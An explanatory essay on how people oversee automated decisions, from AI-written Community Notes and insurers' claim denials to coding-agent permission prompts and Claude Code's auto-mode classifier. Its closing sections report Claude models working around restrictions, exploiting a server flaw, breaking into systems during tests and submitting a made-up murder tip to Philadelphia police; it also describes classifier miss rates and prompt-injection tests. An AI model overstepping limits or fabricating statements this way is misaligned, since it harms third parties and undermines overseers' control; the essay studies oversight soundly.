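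R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by an American think tank, covers the first seven months, up to March 2026:

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes that X displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Share displayed among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

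Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, well sourced and neutral. Their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the human writers. The AI writers worked from lists of posts on which users wanted a note, whereas most people have to find posts for themselves. The second row also overstates the performance of any writer that withdraws its weaker notes before raters reach a verdict. If a writer has 80 helpful and 20 unhelpful notes, its success rate is 80 percent. If it deletes half of the unhelpful ones in time, the rate rises to 89 percent even though its writing is no better. However, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X and found that its notes still did better than the human average after they adjusted for how many ratings each note was likely to get.

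### When AI writes and people only rate

During the seven months that R Street studied, AI systems wrote 7.4 percent of all notes. By June 2026 a single system, the Community Writer, was producing 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones. SpaceXAI built it, but it uses the same public interface and is subject to the same limits as other developers' systems.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and write drafts, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three if those ratings are poor. Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time. The Community Writer produced 52 percent of displayed notes but used only 22 percent of all ratings.

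Miller and colleagues describe AI-written notes as an addition to those written by people. X displayed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than before AI systems began writing them. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42 percent had notes only from AI systems and 30 percent had notes only from people.

The extra notes are mostly a real gain, but people may be writing fewer successful ones. If the Community Writer still had its 52 percent share in September, everyone else produced at most 48 percent of a total that was 1.86 times the old one. That is about 89 percent of the old total, and some of it came from other AI systems. Miller and colleagues think that when a post has only an AI note, people saw it, found it helpful and decided not to write another. People might also have lost interest because an AI system has usually written a note first. Earlier research found that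 people whose first note was successful were much more likely to write again, so newcomers whose notes keep losing out to AI notes may stop.

Raters still decide which notes appear, but they no longer choose most of what they judge. The Community Writer looks for posts on which a note will probably succeed, and a note succeeds when both camps like it. This may steer it away from the divisive claims that the scheme already handles worst. X partly corrects for this by letting it respond to users' requests.

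SpaceXAI also trained one of the two Grok models on what raters had found helpful in the past. Wen and colleagues studied similar training on human approval, and their model became better at getting people to accept wrong answers. Nobody has shown that this has happened with notes, and it is easier to catch there because notes must cite sources. But the success rates above measure raters' approval rather than accuracy, and the best accuracy study predates AI-written notes.

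Writing notes faster does not remove the shortage of ratings either. Fu and colleagues built a system that writes a health note in under two minutes on average. In their tests, an AI judge rated its notes above human ones 90 percent of the time. On X, such a note would still have to wait for volunteers to rate it.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposed a way to shorten that wait in November 2026. X would display a note as soon as the evidence for it was at least as strong as the evidence on which X had displayed earlier notes. The comparison uses eight measures, four for each camp: how strongly its members support the note, how strongly they oppose it, how many have rated it, and how many of those hold views far from the centre. X would publish a note if it met four conditions:

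1. It does at least as well as each of five earlier displayed notes on all eight measures.
2. No note that raters have rejected does at least as well as it on all eight.
3. It has a minimum amount of support, equal to about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass if one more person opposed it as strongly as possible.

Precedents are compared with a new note only by their ratings, not by their subject. A note on vaccines can pass because of five earlier notes about football, as long as raters' support for it is as strong and as broad as it was for those notes.

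Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using only the ratings available at each moment. It would have displayed three-quarters of the notes that X did, a median of 0.9 hours sooner. It would also have displayed 35,945 notes that X did not. If X had used the rule alongside its existing system, it would have shown 39 percent more notes.

Laprevotte judged the quality of the extra notes using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These ratings were 85.8 percent favourable, compared with 90.8 percent for all the notes X had displayed. About a third of the extra notes would have stopped qualifying by the time X fixed their status, so X would have to keep checking them. The test also could not measure how people would have rated a note once it was public.

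The rule would make some kinds of manipulation harder and others easier. One established account could block 5.6 percent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 percent under the existing system. But five accounts acting together could get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0 percent. Because the rule compares support and opposition in each camp separately, an accurate note that most of one camp rejects would usually stay hidden, as it does now.

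## Health insurance and welfare offices: staff who sign off automated decisions

In insurance companies and welfare offices, a single employee often signs off what the software proposes, whereas a correction on X needs the approval of many volunteers who usually disagree with each other. The employee can formally refuse, but how much that power matters in practice depends on how much time they have, what information they can see, and what happens to them if they disagree.

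### What Cigna's doctors signed

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment that was not medically necessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Cigna, which covers or administers plans for about 18 million people, handles some of these reviews with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Rucker and colleagues described it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. It works like this:

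1. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of conditions that justify the procedure.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the claim goes into a batch for a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The director signs the denials electronically.

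Former employees told the reporters that the directors did not see patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 80 doctors over the two months.

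Three directors signed most of the denials. One rejected 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and the third more than 63,000. At the average speed, the first director's decisions would have taken about 40 hours.

Any organisation that puts a person in front of a fast system faces the same arithmetic. Here it is for 10,000 decisions a day and an eight-hour working day:

| Time per decision | Hours of review per day | Full-time reviewers |
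|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | Less than half of one |
| 30 seconds | 83 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 833 | 104 |

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, told the reporters that manually reviewing every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many tests on the PxDx list cost no more than that, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay for them.

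In 2014, for example, Cigna's staff estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added it. The expected saving was roughly $135 per denial, which is probably less than a proper review of each one would have cost.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna had refused to cover. The test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

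Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The directors would therefore hear nothing more about the great majority of the claims they rejected, including any they rejected wrongly.

### Cigna's defence

Cigna (2023) responded that PxDx is software for matching codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In court, Cigna (2025) again denied that it was an algorithm, though it admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, but Cigna is right that PxDx involves no machine learning. This makes little difference to the doctor who signs, because a mistake in the list or in the bill produces a wrong denial just as a mistaken prediction would.

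Cigna also says on its website that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because of the check, since it takes place after treatment. According to the company, doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a denied claim and can resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna says the savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

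Cigna also says that 94 percent of the claims PxDx checks are paid automatically. If the other 6 percent produced the 300,000 denials, the software must have checked about five million claims in those two months. These figures are good evidence that PxDx speeds up payment, but they do not show whether the doctors reviewed the claims that failed. Cigna has not published how often a director looked at a mismatch and decided to pay anyway.

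Cigna and its critics disagree about what "review" involved. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of a lawsuit filed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative figure. Cigna says its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Muney had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims.

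Even by Cigna's account, the directors mostly saw the same information the software had already compared. A doctor who looks at the same two codes and the same policy will nearly always reach the same answer as the software, however long they take. The directors would have needed the patient's file to find out whether the treating doctor had entered the wrong code or the patient was an exception.

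Cigna compares PxDx to the checks that Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, runs on its own bills. But ProPublica's reporters point out that Medicare's system automatically rejects wrongly coded claims and does not deny payment on medical grounds. Cigna had promised its members a medical judgement, and the lawsuit came to centre on that promise.

### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna had produced evidence that it never used the system on their claims. All six lost their claim for the unpaid benefits. The other three could still argue that Cigna broke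 its duty to follow the terms of their plans, and two of them could also argue that it broke a California law that allows only a qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary.

Cigna argued that it had obeyed that law because its doctors made the final decision. Drozd was not persuaded, writing that, on the plaintiffs' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". The ruling suggests that a signature may not satisfy a law requiring a doctor's decision, but it does not establish how long the doctors took, because Drozd had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true.

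One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026, as the parties recorded in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Two remain, and only one still has a claim under the California law. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would have the two sides argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone whose claims PxDx denied. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

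### UnitedHealth's predictions

UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to stop paying for care that patients still needed.

Staff can contribute more here than with PxDx because they can find out how the patient is recovering, but they may also have more to lose by disagreeing. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), published by the health news site STAT, found that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a single 20-day stay, that would allow a difference of less than five hours. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline.

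UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of the company that includes naviHealth, told Becker's the same (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The court has not ruled on whether the program makes these decisions, but it has allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed because UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them.

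The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, but not the source code. UnitedHealth must also identify the members of its internal AI review board and hand over the board's documents about the program. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, also lists performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. These may be the most revealing, because they could show whether staff were penalized for departing from a prediction.

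A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but other policy changes could also have caused the increase.

The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned, and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. The error rate across all denials may be lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if so few people appeal, an insurer that learned of its mistakes only through appeals would miss nearly all of them.

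The case has not reached trial. In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the timetable in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). By August the two sides were arguing over a defence that, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth had left out of its answer the year before.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In 2014 Polish job offices began to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk collected answers to 24 questions on matters such as age, sex, disability, time out of work and willingness to look for a job. Software scored the answers and used the score to assign a profile, which determined what help the office could offer. People in the third profile, whom the software placed furthest from the job market, qualified for little help.

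In Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, the clerk had just interviewed the person and could change the profile. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015) studied the system for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*. They reported that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100 because they had too little time, feared trouble with their supervisors, and believed the computer was objective.

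A low override rate does not prove that the clerks were rubber-stamping. If the software had been right 99.5 percent of the time, a perfect clerk would have changed one profile in 200. Nobody could check how often it was right, because a profile was partly a policy judgement about who deserved which help, and there was no correct answer to compare it with. Still, 24 questions are a thin basis for judging anyone's prospects, and it would be surprising if experienced clerks had found almost nothing to correct.

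The unemployed people did not know how the scoring worked and had no proper way to challenge the result. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, determined what data the offices collected. The government abandoned profiling the following year.

### Why people agree with the machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the cases above, agreeing was the quickest option, the safest for the employee, and often the only one their information supported, so laziness is a poor explanation.

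Even people who are trying to find errors miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff screen luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

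Accurate software also leaves a reviewer more opportunities to do harm. Take a reviewer who catches 80 percent of the software's errors but wrongly reverses 2 percent of its correct decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, this is the result:

| Software's error rate | Errors without review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 218 |
| 5% | 500 | 290 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 380 |

In the top row, the reviewer removes 80 errors and adds 198. This reviewer adds more errors than they remove whenever the software is wrong less than about 2.4 percent of the time. An employee who has learned that the software is usually right may therefore be sensible to defer to it, until the software meets a type of case it handles badly. The table counts all errors equally, but wrongly denying someone care may be far worse than paying for an unnecessary test.

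Disagreeing with an automated decision usually takes more effort than approving it. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, while those who were sceptical of AI at the start found more of the errors. An office that requires a written justification for every override, but none for agreement, creates the same imbalance.

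### Experiments on people and AI together

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested one of the most common defences of automated scoring, that a human makes the final decision. They asked 554 Mechanical Turk workers to read short descriptions of 25 criminal defendants each and estimate how likely each defendant was to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Some workers also saw a statistical model's estimate.

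Participants made more accurate predictions when they saw the model's estimate, but they were still less accurate than the model alone. They could not reliably tell when the model was right, or when they were right themselves. They also added a bias of their own by responding to the model unevenly, raising their estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. The participants were not judges and their answers did not send anyone to jail, which limits how far the result applies to courts.

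*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

Two of the experiments show how this can go either way:

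| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People were good at recognising birds and seem to have known when to ignore the AI. They were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong. In the pooled results too, combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, more tasks will move into the second group.

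Gaube and colleagues use the word "synergy" only when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Detecting the system's errors is a less demanding form. A person might prevent the few worst mistakes without raising average accuracy, but most of the pooled experiments did not measure whether this happened.

Awareness of AI's faults may not be enough to protect against them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice in which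 the researchers had planted errors for three cases.

The doctors scored 84.9 percent when the advice was correct and 73.3 percent when it contained errors in half the cases, though they were free to ignore it. The trial was small and used written cases. Its comparison group received correct AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

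### Staff who did notice

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have a better record. They decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and software gives them a risk score for each one. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) reviewed the screeners' decisions afterwards and found that the screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault and overriding some of the highest scores required a supervisor's approval.

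The screeners had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, so they had their own view of each case and noticed when a score looked strange. By most accounts, Cigna's medical directors had no comparable basis for judging the claims they signed off.

People who have extra information do not always use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the American bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking recent event. A court that urged all its judges to override more often would probably get worse decisions.

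### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together at scale comes from a randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*

In one half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other half, software first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for further tests.

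| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms did not increase, and the radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Cancers found between screenings fell by about 12 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. This matters because some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Even so, the trial gives no sign that relying on the software led radiologists to miss more of the dangerous cancers.

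Experience reduced radiologists' automation bias in one study but did not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 46 percent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

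The Swedish radiologists worked under better conditions than the insurers' staff or the Polish clerks. They had trained for years to read mammograms, and they had the image itself as evidence independent of the software's score. The scores also sorted many of the cancers into a small group of mammograms that two people read, where a careful look was more likely to find one. If a radiologist called a woman back, further tests soon showed whether the suspicion was right, but a Cigna director got no such feedback on denials that nobody appealed.

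The software in the Swedish trial was also accurate. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the researchers deliberately included wrong suggestions, much more often than real screening software makes such mistakes. Because the Swedish trial compared two complete ways of working, it cannot separate the effect of good software from that of good working conditions.

Clinics can also have staff judge a case before they see the software's assessment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a German programme that did this. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. This happened in about 4,000 examinations and led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. The radiologists rejected most of the alerts,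 so they were not just deferring to the software. The programme was not a randomised trial, but the design has the advantage that radiologists who have already formed a view can compare it with the software's.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The speed of human approval is also at issue in a far more serious case, a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the American and Israeli war on the country, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI to help select targets, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can assess targets at the same time, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

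Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so it is not publicly known who approved the target or what information they had.

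## AI agents: people approving actions one at a time

People who use AI agents approve actions on their own computers, sometimes hundreds in a day. They can do this without looking, just as easily as Cigna's medical directors could when they signed off decisions about strangers' bills.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, whereas a simple chatbot only replies. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a crash on the login page, it reads the relevant files, changes them, runs the program and keeps trying until the crash stops. Other agents browse the web, send email or buy things.

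### How permission prompts work

Most of the public figures on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. In its manual mode, which was the standard setting until August 2026, it works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as changing a file or running a command that deletes a folder.
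2. The program pauses and shows the user the proposal.
3. The user allows it, refuses it, or allows it and clicks "don't ask again" for actions of that kind.
4. If the user agrees, the agent acts, reads the result and proposes its next step.

A shopping agent can ask for approval in the same way before it pays for something. In Baum and Laux's terms, this puts the user "in the loop".

Users can reduce the number of actions they have to approve. They can write a rule that always allows a certain type of command, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. They can also turn off all approval prompts with a setting that Anthropic named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Since March 2026 they have had auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the riskier actions.

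Some rules allow more than they seem to. If a user lets the agent run any Python program, the agent can do almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among people who used Claude Code from the command line in June, 5 percent had a rule allowing any command and another 43 percent had a rule nearly as broad. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval prompts turned off.

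### What users do with the prompts

Users who do get prompts approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic put the figure at 93 percent in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. As with the Polish clerks, the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are harmless.

The same company's users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. Some users probably rejected a plan just because they wanted something different, but people do push back when they get a description of the whole job and a chance to change its direction.

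Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts along the way. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

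Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with their employer's database. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start, so tiredness may explain only part of the fall. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert than usual.

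People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), based on millions of interactions, reported that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical run lasted about 45 seconds.

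Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, with the rate rising from 5 percent for people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent, according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking each action and instead stepping in when they see a problem. This would be a move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". But someone who has turned off the prompts can stop a bad action only by interrupting, while a new user can refuse it when prompted. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users are watching more closely.

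Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have had less to correct.

### Why approval wears out

Each approval prompt requires a small security decision, often in the middle of other work. The user sees one command, perhaps to delete a folder called "old_data", and can't tell whether it is safe without finding out what is in the folder and whether anyone still needs it. The agent has to wait while the user checks, which takes a minute, compared with a second to approve. Nearly every time the user approves without checking, nothing bad happens, so the user quickly learns to rely too much on the agent's judgement, a tendency called automation bias.

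Suppose that one proposed action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a developer works through 100 sessions of 100 prompts each. That makes 10,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous. If the developer is as attentive as Anthropic's testers, this is the result:

| | Prompts | Dangerous actions | Share refused | Dangerous actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 prompts of each session | 5,000 | 5 | 17% | 0.85 |
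| Last 50 prompts of each session | 5,000 | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10 | 11% | 1.1 |

About nine of the ten dangerous actions go ahead. If each prompt takes five seconds, the developer spends nearly 14 hours answering prompts to stop about one dangerous action.

The overall refusal rate would not reveal the problem. A developer who refuses 3 percent of prompts, like the average Claude Code user, refuses 300 of the 10,000. In this example, only one of those refusals stops something dangerous, and the other 299 are about mistakes or matters of taste.

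### Rules, automatic checks and undo

The obvious remedy is to ask less often, which Claude Code's auto mode does by first sorting actions by risk. The agent can read and search files without asking, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review and undo the edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files. An AI classifier decides whether to allow everything else, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

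The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. A quick first pass blocks any action that looks doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders only the blocked actions.

On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. The second pass cut this to 0.4 percent, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic has published several estimates of how many the classifier misses:

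| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |

The first figure probably matters most for ordinary use, because those actions came from agents that were trying to help. It is also the least certain, since it rests on only 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

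In the example with ten dangerous actions in 10,000, a classifier that misses 17 percent of dangerous actions would stop about eight of the ten and also block about 40 harmless actions. About one in six of the 48 blocked actions would be dangerous, so reviewing those would be a much better use of a person's attention than reviewing all 10,000, where only one in 1,000 is dangerous.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer way instead of automatically sending the action to a person. The agent then either finds one or asks the user for permission. This keeps interruptions rare, but the user may never learn what the agent tried to do. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual prompts.

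Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3 percent of the manual approval sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work. The safety systems may also flag the two kinds of session for different reasons.

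Another test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards, so auto mode can account for little of this result.

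Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users on 14 August 2026. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic conceded in the earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The testers' results suggest that few people check this carefully, but those who do may well be in charge of the most important systems.

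Undo and spending limits reduce the damage even when nobody notices a mistake. A $50 limit on an agent's purchases caps the loss at $50, however inattentive the user is, and version control can restore a deleted paragraph. Neither is much help once an agent has sent an email, published a confidential file or submitted a form to the police.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Most were examples of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction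 when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, in an automated test by Anthropic in which the model invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The page contained no description of a suspect, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, and submitted the form.

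Anthropic's test instructions barred its Claude model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Most people would call a false murder tip destructive, but the instructions left the model to decide what counted as destructive. The test did not require a person to approve the form before the model submitted it.

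Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip, and when they searched the website's records they found it marked as spam and learned that it had never reached investigators, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The spam label prevented detectives from wasting time on the tip or questioning someone because of it, which Anthropic's review came far too late to do.

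### What a search of the logs can miss

Anthropic had recorded what the model did all along, but records help only if someone looks in the right place for the right thing. The company had learned this earlier in the year, when Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did) and disclosed three incidents on 30 July.

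That search had left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person working full time would have needed more than 75 years to review them at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

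Anthropic published that result on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the false tip. The company has not said whether the tip was among the 481 million transcripts. Even if it was, a search for break-ins could easily have missed it, because the model used a public form as any visitor could.

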